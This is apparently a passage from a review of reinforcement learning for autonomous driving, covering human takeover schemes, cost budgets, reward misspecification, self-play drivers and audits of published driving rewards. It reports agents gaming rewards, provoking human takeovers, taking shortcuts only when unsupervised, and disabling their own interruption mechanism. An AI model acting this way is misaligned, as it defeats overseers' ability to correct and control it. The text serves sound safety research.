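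The catastrophes they chose were all ones that a player could avoid at the last moment. Many head-on crashes can't be avoided that late, because by the time the danger is plain, the car is beside the truck it is overtaking and has nowhere to go. A supervisor would have to block the earlier decision to pull out, which looks harmless 999 times in 1,000.

Takeovers can also teach the policy directly. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people supervise simulated driving and seize the controls when they disliked what the agent was doing. The method gives the agent no reward. When a person takes over in state s, it trains the action values by minimising

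(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

where a_h is the person's action and a_n is the one the agent wanted to take. The usual value updates then spread these labels to earlier states. In tests that included driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, agents learned faster this way than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Peng and colleagues first considered a simpler scheme that gave the agent a reward of +1 whenever the human was in control. The agent learned to misbehave all the time, because this made the human take over. The final method removes that incentive by labelling the agent's own action −1.

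Other recent methods try to save human effort. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a human as backup. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) combines a policy learned from human guidance with one that seeks reward, and uses the second only where there is high confidence that it will earn a higher return. That confidence comes from estimated returns, so a run of lucky passes could raise it, as it raised the car's estimate in the truck example.

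The agent could also decide when to ask for help. In Plaut and colleagues' model, it can ask a mentor, such as a backup driver, to show it what to do. It relies on earlier answers in similar situations and asks again when a situation is unfamiliar. In 2024 they proved that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting without catastrophes, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can fall to zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn high reward.

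These guarantees could take a very long time to become useful. The bound on regret in the 2025 paper grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, after a million steps the bound on average regret per step falls to 3 per cent of its initial level with one feature, but only to 53 per cent with ten, and describing a busy road takes many more than ten.

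### Limiting expected cost during training

Algorithms that limit an expected cost usually have to exceed the limit before they can correct for it. In the earlier example, the car passes every truck until the seventh update of the lane price. If the program updates the price after every 1,000 trips, the car makes 7,000 passes and has about seven head-on crashes by then. During the swings that follow, it still crashes about once every 4,000 trips.

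Controlling the penalty better reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. Even in its best case, Zhang and colleagues' method left about a quarter of them.

Some algorithms guarantee that the agent respects a limit it doesn't know at the start. Plaut, Zhu and Russell name two, and both need regular resets, direct observation of the quantity being limited, and a policy known to be strictly safe. For a car, that policy could be to stay behind every truck. The car can also observe its time in the oncoming lane. But it can't observe the crash risk of a pass, only whether a crash happened.

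### When the filter comes off

A filter stops the dangerous act but doesn't change which act would earn the most reward without it. Suppose the crash penalty is only 10,000 points, so small that passing is still the best policy. If a filter blocks every pass and deducts 50 points for each attempt, the car soon stops trying. If the designers then remove the filter and its deduction and let the car keep learning, its first exploratory pass will probably go well, and it will pass the next truck too.

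The car may not need that first pass. If the filter allowed passing on clear straights and blocked it on blind bends, the car has learned that passing earns reward and has never had a bad outcome from it. A policy that doesn't distinguish well between the two kinds of road will pass on both.

A correct reward helps, but Saunders and colleagues found that it may not be enough to prevent catastrophes. They trained some agents under a human who blocked every catastrophe, then stopped the blocking and relied on penalties. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe. Catastrophes became rare, but their rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. In *Pong*, this was because the agent forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause one from time to time to relearn it. Their own scheme therefore never stops the blocking.

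Huang and colleagues' van is a small example of the same difference between what a policy selects and what the vehicle does. When they replayed road recordings through the policy, it selected speeds of 32 to 34 kilometres per hour on a clear road, but the safety layer limited the actual van to 15.

An agent that can detect whether the filter is on can learn to behave safely only when it is. In one of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and it can observe whether the supervisor is there. The policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. In another environment, the agent earns more reward on average by pressing a button that disables its own interruption mechanism.

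Peng and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because the agent has no separate reward for speed. It learns its preferences from the supervisor's takeovers and keeps them after the supervisor leaves. But the method treats any action the supervisor doesn't interrupt as acceptable, so a supervisor who lets the car overtake on an empty blind bend teaches it to do so again.

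## Simulator experiments on speed, rules and the oncoming lane

A simulated car rewarded only for speed learns to drive on the wrong side of the road. Carrara and colleagues set up this case to test the budgets they propose as an alternative to penalties. Their car drives on a two-lane road with slow vehicles ahead and oncoming vehicles in the opposite lane. Each drive lasts 15 seconds, and the other vehicles vary in number, position and speed. At every step the car can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on unchanged.

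The reward is proportional to the car's speed. A separate cost of 1/H applies to each step in the oncoming lane, where H is the number of steps in the drive, so the total cost is the share of the drive spent in that lane. Using the oncoming lane increases the reward only because it lets the car get past slow traffic, as in the truck example.

The budget is the maximum average share of its driving that the car may do on the wrong side of the road. It is an input to the policy, so one neural network can drive under any budget without retraining. The paper describes example drives at three budgets.

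| Budget | Time allowed in the opposite lane | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 15 seconds | Moves into the opposite lane at once, passes slower vehicles as fast as it can, and dodges oncoming traffic |
| 0.2 | 3 seconds on average | Sometimes overtakes the vehicle ahead, then promptly returns to its lane |
| 0 | None | Stays in its lane and drives slowly |

A budget of 1 has no effect as a limit, so the first row shows what the speed reward produces by itself.

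Over ten training runs, the car with a budget of 0 still drove in the opposite lane for an average of about 1.5 seconds per drive (a cost of about 0.1), even though it appeared to obey completely in the example drive. Carrara and colleagues explain that the policy underestimated how much wrong-side driving its actions would lead to. They suggest this happened because training relies on sampled outcomes instead of true averages, and because a neural network only approximates the values it learns. An action filter built on the same kind of estimate, such as Brahmanage and Kumar's, could let the same mistakes through.

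The experiment compared the budgeted policy with ten others, each trained with its own fixed penalty λ for time in the opposite lane. The single budgeted network achieved almost as good a trade-off between speed and time in that lane as the ten policies together. It also controlled the average time in the opposite lane better and varied less between training runs.

A fixed penalty can produce similar driving to a budget if the designer tries enough values of λ. But the designer can't tell from λ how long the car will spend on the wrong side, and so has to train a policy, measure its time there and try again. A budget sets the intended share of time directly. The results compare speed with time in the oncoming lane, not with crashes, so they don't show how dangerous the driving was.

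### When exploration misses the safe route

Another experiment in the same paper shows that exploration can determine whether an agent has a safe alternative. A small maze has a risky corridor with high rewards that come at a cost, and a safe corridor with low rewards and no cost. The best reward in each corridor is at the far end, so an agent that takes only a few steps in never finds it.

Carrara and colleagues collected experience in this maze with two agents. The first used epsilon-greedy exploration, starting with random moves and gradually shifting to those it expected to earn the most reward. It concentrated on the risky corridor and ignored the safe one. The second drew a new random budget before each attempt and explored within it, so it went down both corridors.

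The researchers then trained a budgeted policy on each set of experience. The policy that learned from the reward-seeking agent did badly at low budgets, because its data contained too little about the safe corridor. The policy that learned from the agent with random budgets did well at every budget. A car that has practised mainly in the oncoming lane could similarly know little about making good progress behind a truck if its designers later forbid passing.

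### Penalties for breaking traffic rules

In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) tested whether penalties for breaking traffic rules make learned driving safer. They trained 40 simulated cars that shared one policy on a small road network with nine intersections, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The roads were one-way, so the experiment did not test wrong-side driving.

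At each step, a car received

r = v/50 − (number of rules broken)

where v is its speed and 50 is the top speed. There were three rules: slow down to 10 at intersections, keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, and return to the right-hand lane when it is free. In the comparison runs, breaking a rule cost nothing. The weights are severe. A car at top speed that breaks one rule earns nothing for that step, and a car that breaks two loses a point.

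The reward had no explicit crash penalty. After a crash, a car stood still for two seconds of simulated time and earned nothing. In one version the car then disappeared from the road, and in the other it drove on.

The cars trained with penalties were slower and had fewer collisions in both versions. Their speeds also varied less from car to car. The cars trained without penalties would have been faster if wrecks had not kept blocking their way.

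Talamini and colleagues then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. Without rules, collisions kept rising as they added cars. With rules, there were far fewer collisions, but the roads became congested, and adding cars beyond a certain number no longer increased the total distance driven.

Some of this safety probably comes from a speed limit hidden in the distance rule. A car can see only 50 units ahead, and the rule treats an empty road as if there were another car at that distance. By the usual stopping-distance formula, v²/2a, a car with this simulator's brakes needs more than 50 units to stop at any speed above about 13, roughly a quarter of its top speed. Above that speed, it breaks the rule even on an empty road. The experiment shows that penalties change what the cars learn, but it can't separate the benefit of the rules from the benefit of driving slowly.

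The paper also reports that the cars stayed safer after training, when they were no longer penalized for breaking rules. This is only limited reassurance, because the cars had stopped learning by then and couldn't discover that breaking a rule had become worthwhile.

Choosing the size of a speed reward can take several attempts. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on simulated highway driving, vehicles given a high reward for speed only accelerated and soon crashed. After the researchers lowered the reward, the vehicles learned to change lanes to survive longer, but they could get stuck switching lanes forever. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

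### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

The best-known case of an agent going the wrong way for reward comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing quickly. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

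Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. They also varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

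Five of the nine faulty rewards led to poor true performance. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the true score dropped sharply. Three of these four were in the traffic task, where the true aim was short travel times with little acceleration.

| Fault in the traffic reward | True performance fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
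| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Average speed is the clearest case. Cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The highway traffic then flowed freely, and because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, the average speed rose. The average travel time got worse because the stopped cars made no progress.

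Average speed and average travel time can both rise, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on a highway 2,800 metres long and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second and take 112 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 28 metres per second and take 100 seconds, and the waiting car is still there when the simulation ends after ten minutes. Staying put raises the average speed from 25 to 26.7 metres per second, but it also raises the average travel time from 112 to about 124 seconds.

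Finer control had a similar effect to a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, its score on the faulty reward stayed about the same, but its true performance fell.

Pan and colleagues found that checking whether a proxy reward rises and falls with the true one isn't enough to catch a faulty proxy, because in most cases the two were positively correlated and agents still exploited the difference. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had approved. Each detector performed poorly on at least one task. On the merging problem with average speed, one of them rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

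More capability was not always harmful. Four of the nine faults caused no loss, and in the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting scored more real points as their networks grew. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers make harmful mistakes.

None of the nine cases involves the oncoming lane, but a similar sudden change could happen there. A small network may stay behind the truck only because it can't time a pass. If the designers find that network safe in tests and then train a larger one on the same reward, the larger one may start to overtake.

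### Drivers trained by self-play

Recent simulated drivers are far more capable than the ones in these experiments. Several learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained Gigaflow on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They rewarded it for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre of the lane and facing the right way along it, and penalised it for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh manoeuvres.

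The weight on each part varies at random from car to car, and every car receives its own weights as an input. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a rare few drive against traffic. The designers vary the weights so that the other cars learn to cope with unpredictable drivers. Because the weights are an input, the designers can also make the same network drive carefully or against traffic by changing them.

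Gigaflow's cars can enter the oncoming lane for good reasons too. In one test, a car moved there briefly to avoid a vehicle accelerating towards it from behind. In another, a car overtook when the vehicle ahead stopped. Counting seconds in the oncoming lane would not distinguish these manoeuvres from a shortcut.

On a benchmark built from recorded traffic, Gigaflow had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that in five of them the policy was at fault and could have avoided it. The figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from an easier test, in which they reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movement, let the cars react more often and gave every car weights that put safety first. The traffic therefore had few if any of the reckless drivers from training.

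Cornelisse and colleagues ignore lane direction, so a car in the oncoming lane is penalized only if it hits something or leaves the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a term for the angle between the car and its lane. It also stops a car on the spot for colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, but not for driving the wrong way. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) treats alignment with the lane when the car reaches its goal as a preference, not a strict requirement.

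Some of these designs also reduce the incentive to hurry. The highway system adjusts its progress reward for speed, so a car doesn't get more reward just for covering more ground. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* bases each car's speed limit on the highest speed of the human driver in the same recording. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* penalises a car when its time to collision falls below a threshold, which can discourage close passes even when no crash follows. The threshold ranges from 0 to 10 seconds during training.

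Without such terms, simulated drivers rush. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* gives its cars 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away 1 for a collision or leaving the road. The paper attributes their hurry to discounting, which makes an early goal worth more than a late one. Cars trained by self-play alone deviated from human drivers in the same scenes by an average of 13.3 metres along the road and 2.4 metres to the side. Adding a little human data reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

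Despite the paper's warning about wrong-side driving, these measurements mostly show a car going too fast. Its sideways error averaged 2.4 metres, which is less than the width of a lane, and usually came from swerving around other vehicles. That average could still include occasional trips into the oncoming lane.

### The oncoming lane as a way round a penalty

In the clearest recent case of wrong-side driving for reward, Sisask et al. found that cars at traffic lights used the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. The reward included a penalty for facing against the lane, and the reward weights may explain why it failed to prevent the detour.

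At the test settings, a car facing directly against its lane loses about 0.25 points per second, assuming that the simulator measures the angle against the lane the car is in. Crossing a red stop line loses 1 point. A two-second detour through the oncoming lane therefore loses about 0.5 points, half as much as running the light in the car's own lane. Waiting has no direct penalty, but it delays the next waypoints on the route, which are worth 0.25 points each. During training, the lane penalty for half the cars was at most a tenth of the test setting.

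Sisask et al. propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses. This would remove the advantage of the detour without forbidding the oncoming lane elsewhere. They also note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although its reward for traffic lights was, as far as they know, very similar. The same loophole doesn't always lead to the same behaviour, and they don't know why it led to the detour in their case.

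Their cars also used the oncoming lane to pass other vehicles, with worse results. Under the better of their two policies, the car had 15 collisions with other vehicles across three sets of test routes, including three while passing in the oncoming lane. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass when another vehicle was approaching. Both vehicles braked in time, then stood facing each other, and neither gave way.

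These standoffs point to a weakness of self-play. Sisask et al. conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. During training, the oncoming car is usually controlled by a copy of the same policy, so the two learn to resolve such encounters together. The test traffic followed different rules. On a real road, a car that pulls out and relies on the oncoming driver to make room is dangerous, even if this always worked in training.

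The crash penalty, which varied from car to car in training, influenced how the cars drove. Pairs in which both cars had a penalty below a tenth of the maximum made up only 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. For leaving the road, raising the penalty made the cars more careful only up to about a quarter of its maximum, presumably because beyond that point the penalty already outweighed any gain from leaving the road.

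### What a simulator leaves out

Many simulated drives are too short for the pass in the truck example, which takes 20 seconds and needs about 1,000 metres of clear road. The scenes in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* last 9 seconds, and a car observes only neighbours within 50 metres. Sisask et al. use longer drives, of 20 to 40 seconds, but their cars see only 100 metres ahead. Two approaching cars, each travelling at 25 metres per second, close that distance in 2 seconds. A policy can score well in these tests without having to judge a long overtaking manoeuvre.

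Some simulators also prevent the shortcut by accident. *Argus* (2026) trains driving policies on camera images that a neural network reconstructs from recorded drives. The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so the simulator penalises the car when it is more than 2 metres to the side and ends the drive at 4 metres. Moving over by one lane, about 3.5 metres, reduces the reward by nearly 0.4 points per second and brings the car close to that cut-off. If the human driver stayed behind the truck, the simulated car has little chance to do anything else. Its good behaviour in those scenes is therefore weak evidence about what it would do on a road without those limits.

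Blind bends are another gap. Sisask et al. assume that the car has a perfect view of its surroundings, and they say their training still needs to include hidden objects and detection errors. Gigaflow hides some vehicles and adds noise, but it largely leaves out cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that techniques for moving policies from simulation to reality must come before any claims about how well such policies work in the physical world.

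The behaviour of other road users also depends on the simulator. Replayed human drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so an oncoming driver won't brake for a car on the wrong side. Simulated drivers that run copies of the car's own policy may give way too readily. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all share one model of how they move. *SHRED* instead trains each group with its own movement model, rewards and goals.

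Safety in one kind of simulated traffic doesn't guarantee safety in another. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cars trained only against replayed human traffic had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in that traffic. The rate was 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves.

The most important missing number is the chance that a pass ends in a crash. In the truck example, the crash penalty has to exceed 20 divided by that chance to keep the car behind the truck. A simulator can test whether a car stays in its lane at a given level of risk, but that level depends on the traffic its programmers put in. Suppose one pass in 1,000 ends in a head-on crash on their simulated road. With a penalty of 30,000, the car learns to stay behind the truck. If the next simulated road has half as much oncoming traffic and half the risk,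 the same penalty makes passing the best policy, and the car crashes head-on once in every 2,000 passes.

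## What audits of published driving rewards found

The crash penalties in the truck example are invented. To find out what real ones look like, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected venues for self-driving research. They chose 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so they wrote to the authors.

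The audits used eight checks to judge the rewards. A reward is faulty if it fails any of the first four, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for its results | 13 of 19 papers use shaping |
| 2. Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
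| 3. Indifference point | More crash risk allowed than people would accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained cars repeat bad behaviour that earns points | One mild case, in a racing game |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome that matters is absent | No count |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the car drives well | All 8 teams who described their process |
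| 8. Incomplete description | Readers can't reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

### A crash halfway against a parked car

The second check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards allow the comparison (collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth task), and seven of those nine give the crash a higher score.

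| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, large charge for the opposite lane | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving, separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
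| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Most of the failing rewards give points for speed or distance at every step, so a car that crashes halfway keeps about half the points for a full trip, and the crash penalty hardly reduces that. In the original CARLA reward, for example, a car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for a total wreck.

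Knox and colleagues doubt that half a trip should earn half the reward. They compare a ride service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both services make the same average progress, but they would choose the one that cancels for their own commutes.

A safe arrival still scores highest in every row, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The faulty ranking matters when some risk is unavoidable, such as when the car pulls out to pass the truck.

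### How many crashes a reward allows

The third check puts a number on that risk. It looks for the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose a reward function scores arriving at 100, staying parked at 0 and crashing at −10. If p is the probability of arriving, driving breaks even with parking when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, so p is 1/11. Driving therefore scores higher than parking whenever fewer than 10 trips in 11 end in a crash. With a crash score of −1,000, the break-even point is still one crash in 11 trips. Moving it to one crash in 100,000 trips requires a crash score of about −10 million.

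The seven rewards that failed the parked-car test have no break-even point, because driving outscores parking even if every trip ends in a crash. The junction reward breaks even at about one crash for every five safe crossings. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962, or about 25 safe trips per crash. Those trips are only 40 metres long, so this works out at one crash per kilometre. (The audit's appendix prints a crash score of −516 for this reward, but its value of p follows only if the penalty includes the car's speed, which gives the −2,342 in the table.)

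Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with police-reported crash rates of American drivers. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds crash most often per kilometre, and an earlier study estimated that alcohol above the usual legal limit multiplies crash risk by 37. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk driver of that age. Even the strictest, the crowd reward, scores driving above parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as such a driver.

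The comparison is rough, since police never hear of many minor collisions, and the crowd reward concerns a car averaging 1.35 metres per second. Its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed, which comes to 625,500 at 25 metres per second. Like the truck example, it also deducts one point per second. As written, the penalty covers pedestrians and static obstacles. If it also applied to other vehicles, the car would pass the truck only if fewer than one pass in about 31,000 ended in a crash. The reward could therefore be strict enough on a country road, even though it looks reckless at walking pace.

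### Tuning until the car looks right

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Knox and colleagues object that designing a reward by trial and error fits it to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers then probably train the final version for longer, and nobody has checked what the reward leads to under those conditions. Any later comparison between algorithms also favours the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms that designers keep separate from the true reward, and when watching the car changes the designers' minds about what they want.

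They found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that tuning had removed them. But tuning only removes faults that designers notice.

A more recent reward did have a conspicuous loophole. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained a widely used driving agent called Roach, whose reward includes points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns all of those points. Early in training, some cars learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed as they approached a green light, presumably to improve their chances of catching the next red.

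### What the audit can't settle

The 10 papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research prototypes, so the audit can't show which rewards companies with cars on public roads use. Knox and colleagues also chose the papers arbitrarily, so the result of seven out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. They had to assume details such as a trip length of one kilometre, though they expect other reasonable assumptions would give the same conclusions.

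These calculations leave out discounting, which can change what a car learns. For example, under the second reward in the table, at each step of a tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in kilometres per hour and loses 100 points if it overlaps the opposite lane. If it goes round a broken-down vehicle at 60, it loses a net 40 points per step for 5 seconds, or 2,000 in all, and earns them back within 4 seconds of returning to its lane. Without discounting, going round is better than waiting. But the car was trained with a discount rate of 0.9 per step, at which a reward 5 seconds away counts for half a per cent of its value. Going round is then worth about −395 and waiting is worth 0, so the best policy is to wait.

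A break-even crash rate also doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the car earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses a fixed amount plus a tenth of its speed for a crash. With the fixed amount at 3, a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points, so driving breaks even with parking if the car crashes on 20 per cent of trips and incurs no other penalties. In tests, the car caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of scenes. Cutting the fixed amount to 0.3 raises the break-even rate to 43 per cent, but the measured rate rose only to 4.9 per cent.

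The cars crashed far less often than their reward allowed, probably because a car usually gives up little reward to avoid a crash and can then collect the points for arriving. Passing the truck is different, because the car can avoid the danger only by giving up the time it would save.

### Later reviews

In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted driving rewards by aim: safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Most papers added the terms for these aims together, which leaves open what should happen when the aims conflict. Nine papers left out comfort. Some progress terms rewarded speed or distance even when the car was driving away from its goal.

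The reward functions in three papers directly rewarded overtaking. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the purpose of overtaking as faster progress at minimal risk. That description fits a clear highway better than a two-way road with bends. They also found no reward that could relax one traffic rule to satisfy another, as a driver does when crossing the centre line to get round a broken-down vehicle.

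At least five of the 10 papers Knox and colleagues audited also appear in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues, so the review is not an independent check on the earlier audit. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand for a task as complex as driving. They suggest building an automatic method, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

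*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another way to automate audits, using model checking, a software engineering technique that searches the possible states of a formal model for violations of a rule. The paper models the reward together with the vehicle, ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort, and tests the design before any training. One test checks whether other rewards can ever compensate for a loss of safety reward. If a test fails, the designers get an example of the failure.

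This could expose a reward under which saving time can outweigh crashing before a car learns to exploit it, but the result depends on how safety is defined. In the paper's example, a car counts as safe when its distance from an obstacle is above a threshold. By that definition, pulling out on a blind bend is safe until an oncoming car is within that threshold.

Several reviews from 2025 catalogue the variety of rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms, including a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car would receive this bonus in full. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which builds on the Karlsruhe categories, argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real traffic.

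*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a move away from rewards that are fixed, hand-written sums. In one system, AutoReward, a language model writes the reward function and revises it using feedback from training. This automates the trial and error that worried Knox and colleagues, so the reward functions it produces need the same checks.

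### The parked-car test on a newer reward

Jaeger and colleagues published their reward in enough detail for the test to be repeated. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it completed in that step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that shrink when it speeds, drives uncomfortably or breaks certain other rules. A collision ends the trip and deducts 1 point.

A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, a parked car scores 0 and a safe arrival scores 100. The reward therefore fails in the same way as seven of the nine older ones. To allow only one crash in 100,000 trips, the deduction for a crash would have to be about 10 million instead of 1. Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that a car early in training doesn't learn to stay parked. The best possible drive under their reward is also the best possible drive on the benchmark, as they point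 out, but a safe arrival had the highest score under all nine older rewards too.

They adapted the reward for a second simulator, nuPlan, where every drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Cars trained there drove aggressively, because they could earn no more reward after finishing. The adapted reward gives 60 of its 100 points for surviving to the end. A parked car now scores 60 and a car that crashes halfway scores about 50, so this version passes the test. However, driving still scores higher on average than parking until about 79 per cent of trips end in a crash.

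Low crash penalties are still in use. *TerraTransfer++*, a driving system from October 2026, takes most of its reward function from Gigaflow. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and the weight on collisions varies at random between 0 and 3. If each trip has one goal and a crash loses 3 points, the car breaks even when it crashes on one trip in four.

The reward in *CaRL* would nevertheless keep the car behind the truck. One of its factors falls to zero in the oncoming lane, so the car earns nothing for the distance it covers there. If the pass takes 20 seconds at 25 metres per second, the car covers 500 metres in that lane. On a 2-kilometre trip that is a quarter of the distance, so the car scores 75 instead of 100.

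The crash penalty plays no part in that result. The reward has no term for time, so the car's only reason to hurry is that future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. Without the lane factor, this discounting would make passing the truck worthwhile even if one pass in three ended in a head-on crash 10 seconds after the car pulled out.

### Rewarding outcomes or behaviour

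The lane factor is suspect by the audit's standards. Knox and colleagues follow the rule that a reward should measure what the designers want to achieve, not how they think the agent should achieve it. Both Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's textbook give this rule. Fuel use and collisions are both outcomes, so a car that burns more fuel to avoid a collision has made a good trade if the weights are right. Staying in lane is only a means to a safe trip, so a car should not give up safety for its lane score, for example by failing to swerve away from a pedestrian.

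Experiments give this view some support. Sisask et al. used a stop line to measure behaviour, and their cars drove round the end of it. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simpler reward with Roach's, which scores position, heading and speed separately. When they quadrupled the experience behind each update, the Roach-trained cars' score on the CARLA benchmark fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the cars didn't drive at all, because standing still earned high rewards for position and heading. With the simpler reward, the benchmark score rose from 21 to 38.

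The simpler reward did worse in nuPlan, where cars start at the speed of a human driver and can't stay parked. It scored 91.3, against 93.9 for a weighted sum of separate terms, although the policy trained with the weighted sum also had twice as much training data.

A lane penalty can also have less effect than its designers expect. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* cut the weight on lane direction by 98 per cent, and the share of driving out of line with the lane stayed at about 10 per cent. The paper concludes that the other reward terms largely determine how well the car keeps to its lane. But those terms still include points for moving in the lane's direction, so the test doesn't show what a car would do with no lane terms.

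The main argument for penalising wrong-lane driving directly is that a lane penalty, unlike a crash penalty, has the same effect however much oncoming traffic the simulator contains. Jaeger and colleagues also found such terms hard to omit. They say their reward specifies "what to do, not how to do it", but it reduces the car's points when it strays from the lane centre. They report that without that term, the car learned to drive but had no concept of lanes.

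Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. Knox and colleagues count obeying the law as one, although they admit that fines, court time and prison are hard to add up and that laws differ between regions. One of the 19 papers they reviewed rewards keeping to the right when that lane is free. They say whether this is shaping depends on where the car is, because some American states require it. By the same reasoning, a penalty for illegal overtaking belongs in the true reward, but a penalty for every second in the oncoming lane is shaping because it also applies to legal overtaking.

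The details of a lane penalty can matter more than its classification. CARLA's original reward deducts 2 points when the car moves fully into the other lane and restores them when it returns. Without discounting, the total over a completed pass is zero, so the term behaves like the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues and can't make passing a worse choice. With steps of a tenth of a second and the discount rate of 0.99 that the paper's first author believes the team used, a 20-second pass has a net penalty of just under 2 points, but driving at 25 metres per second instead of 20 during the pass adds about 43 points.

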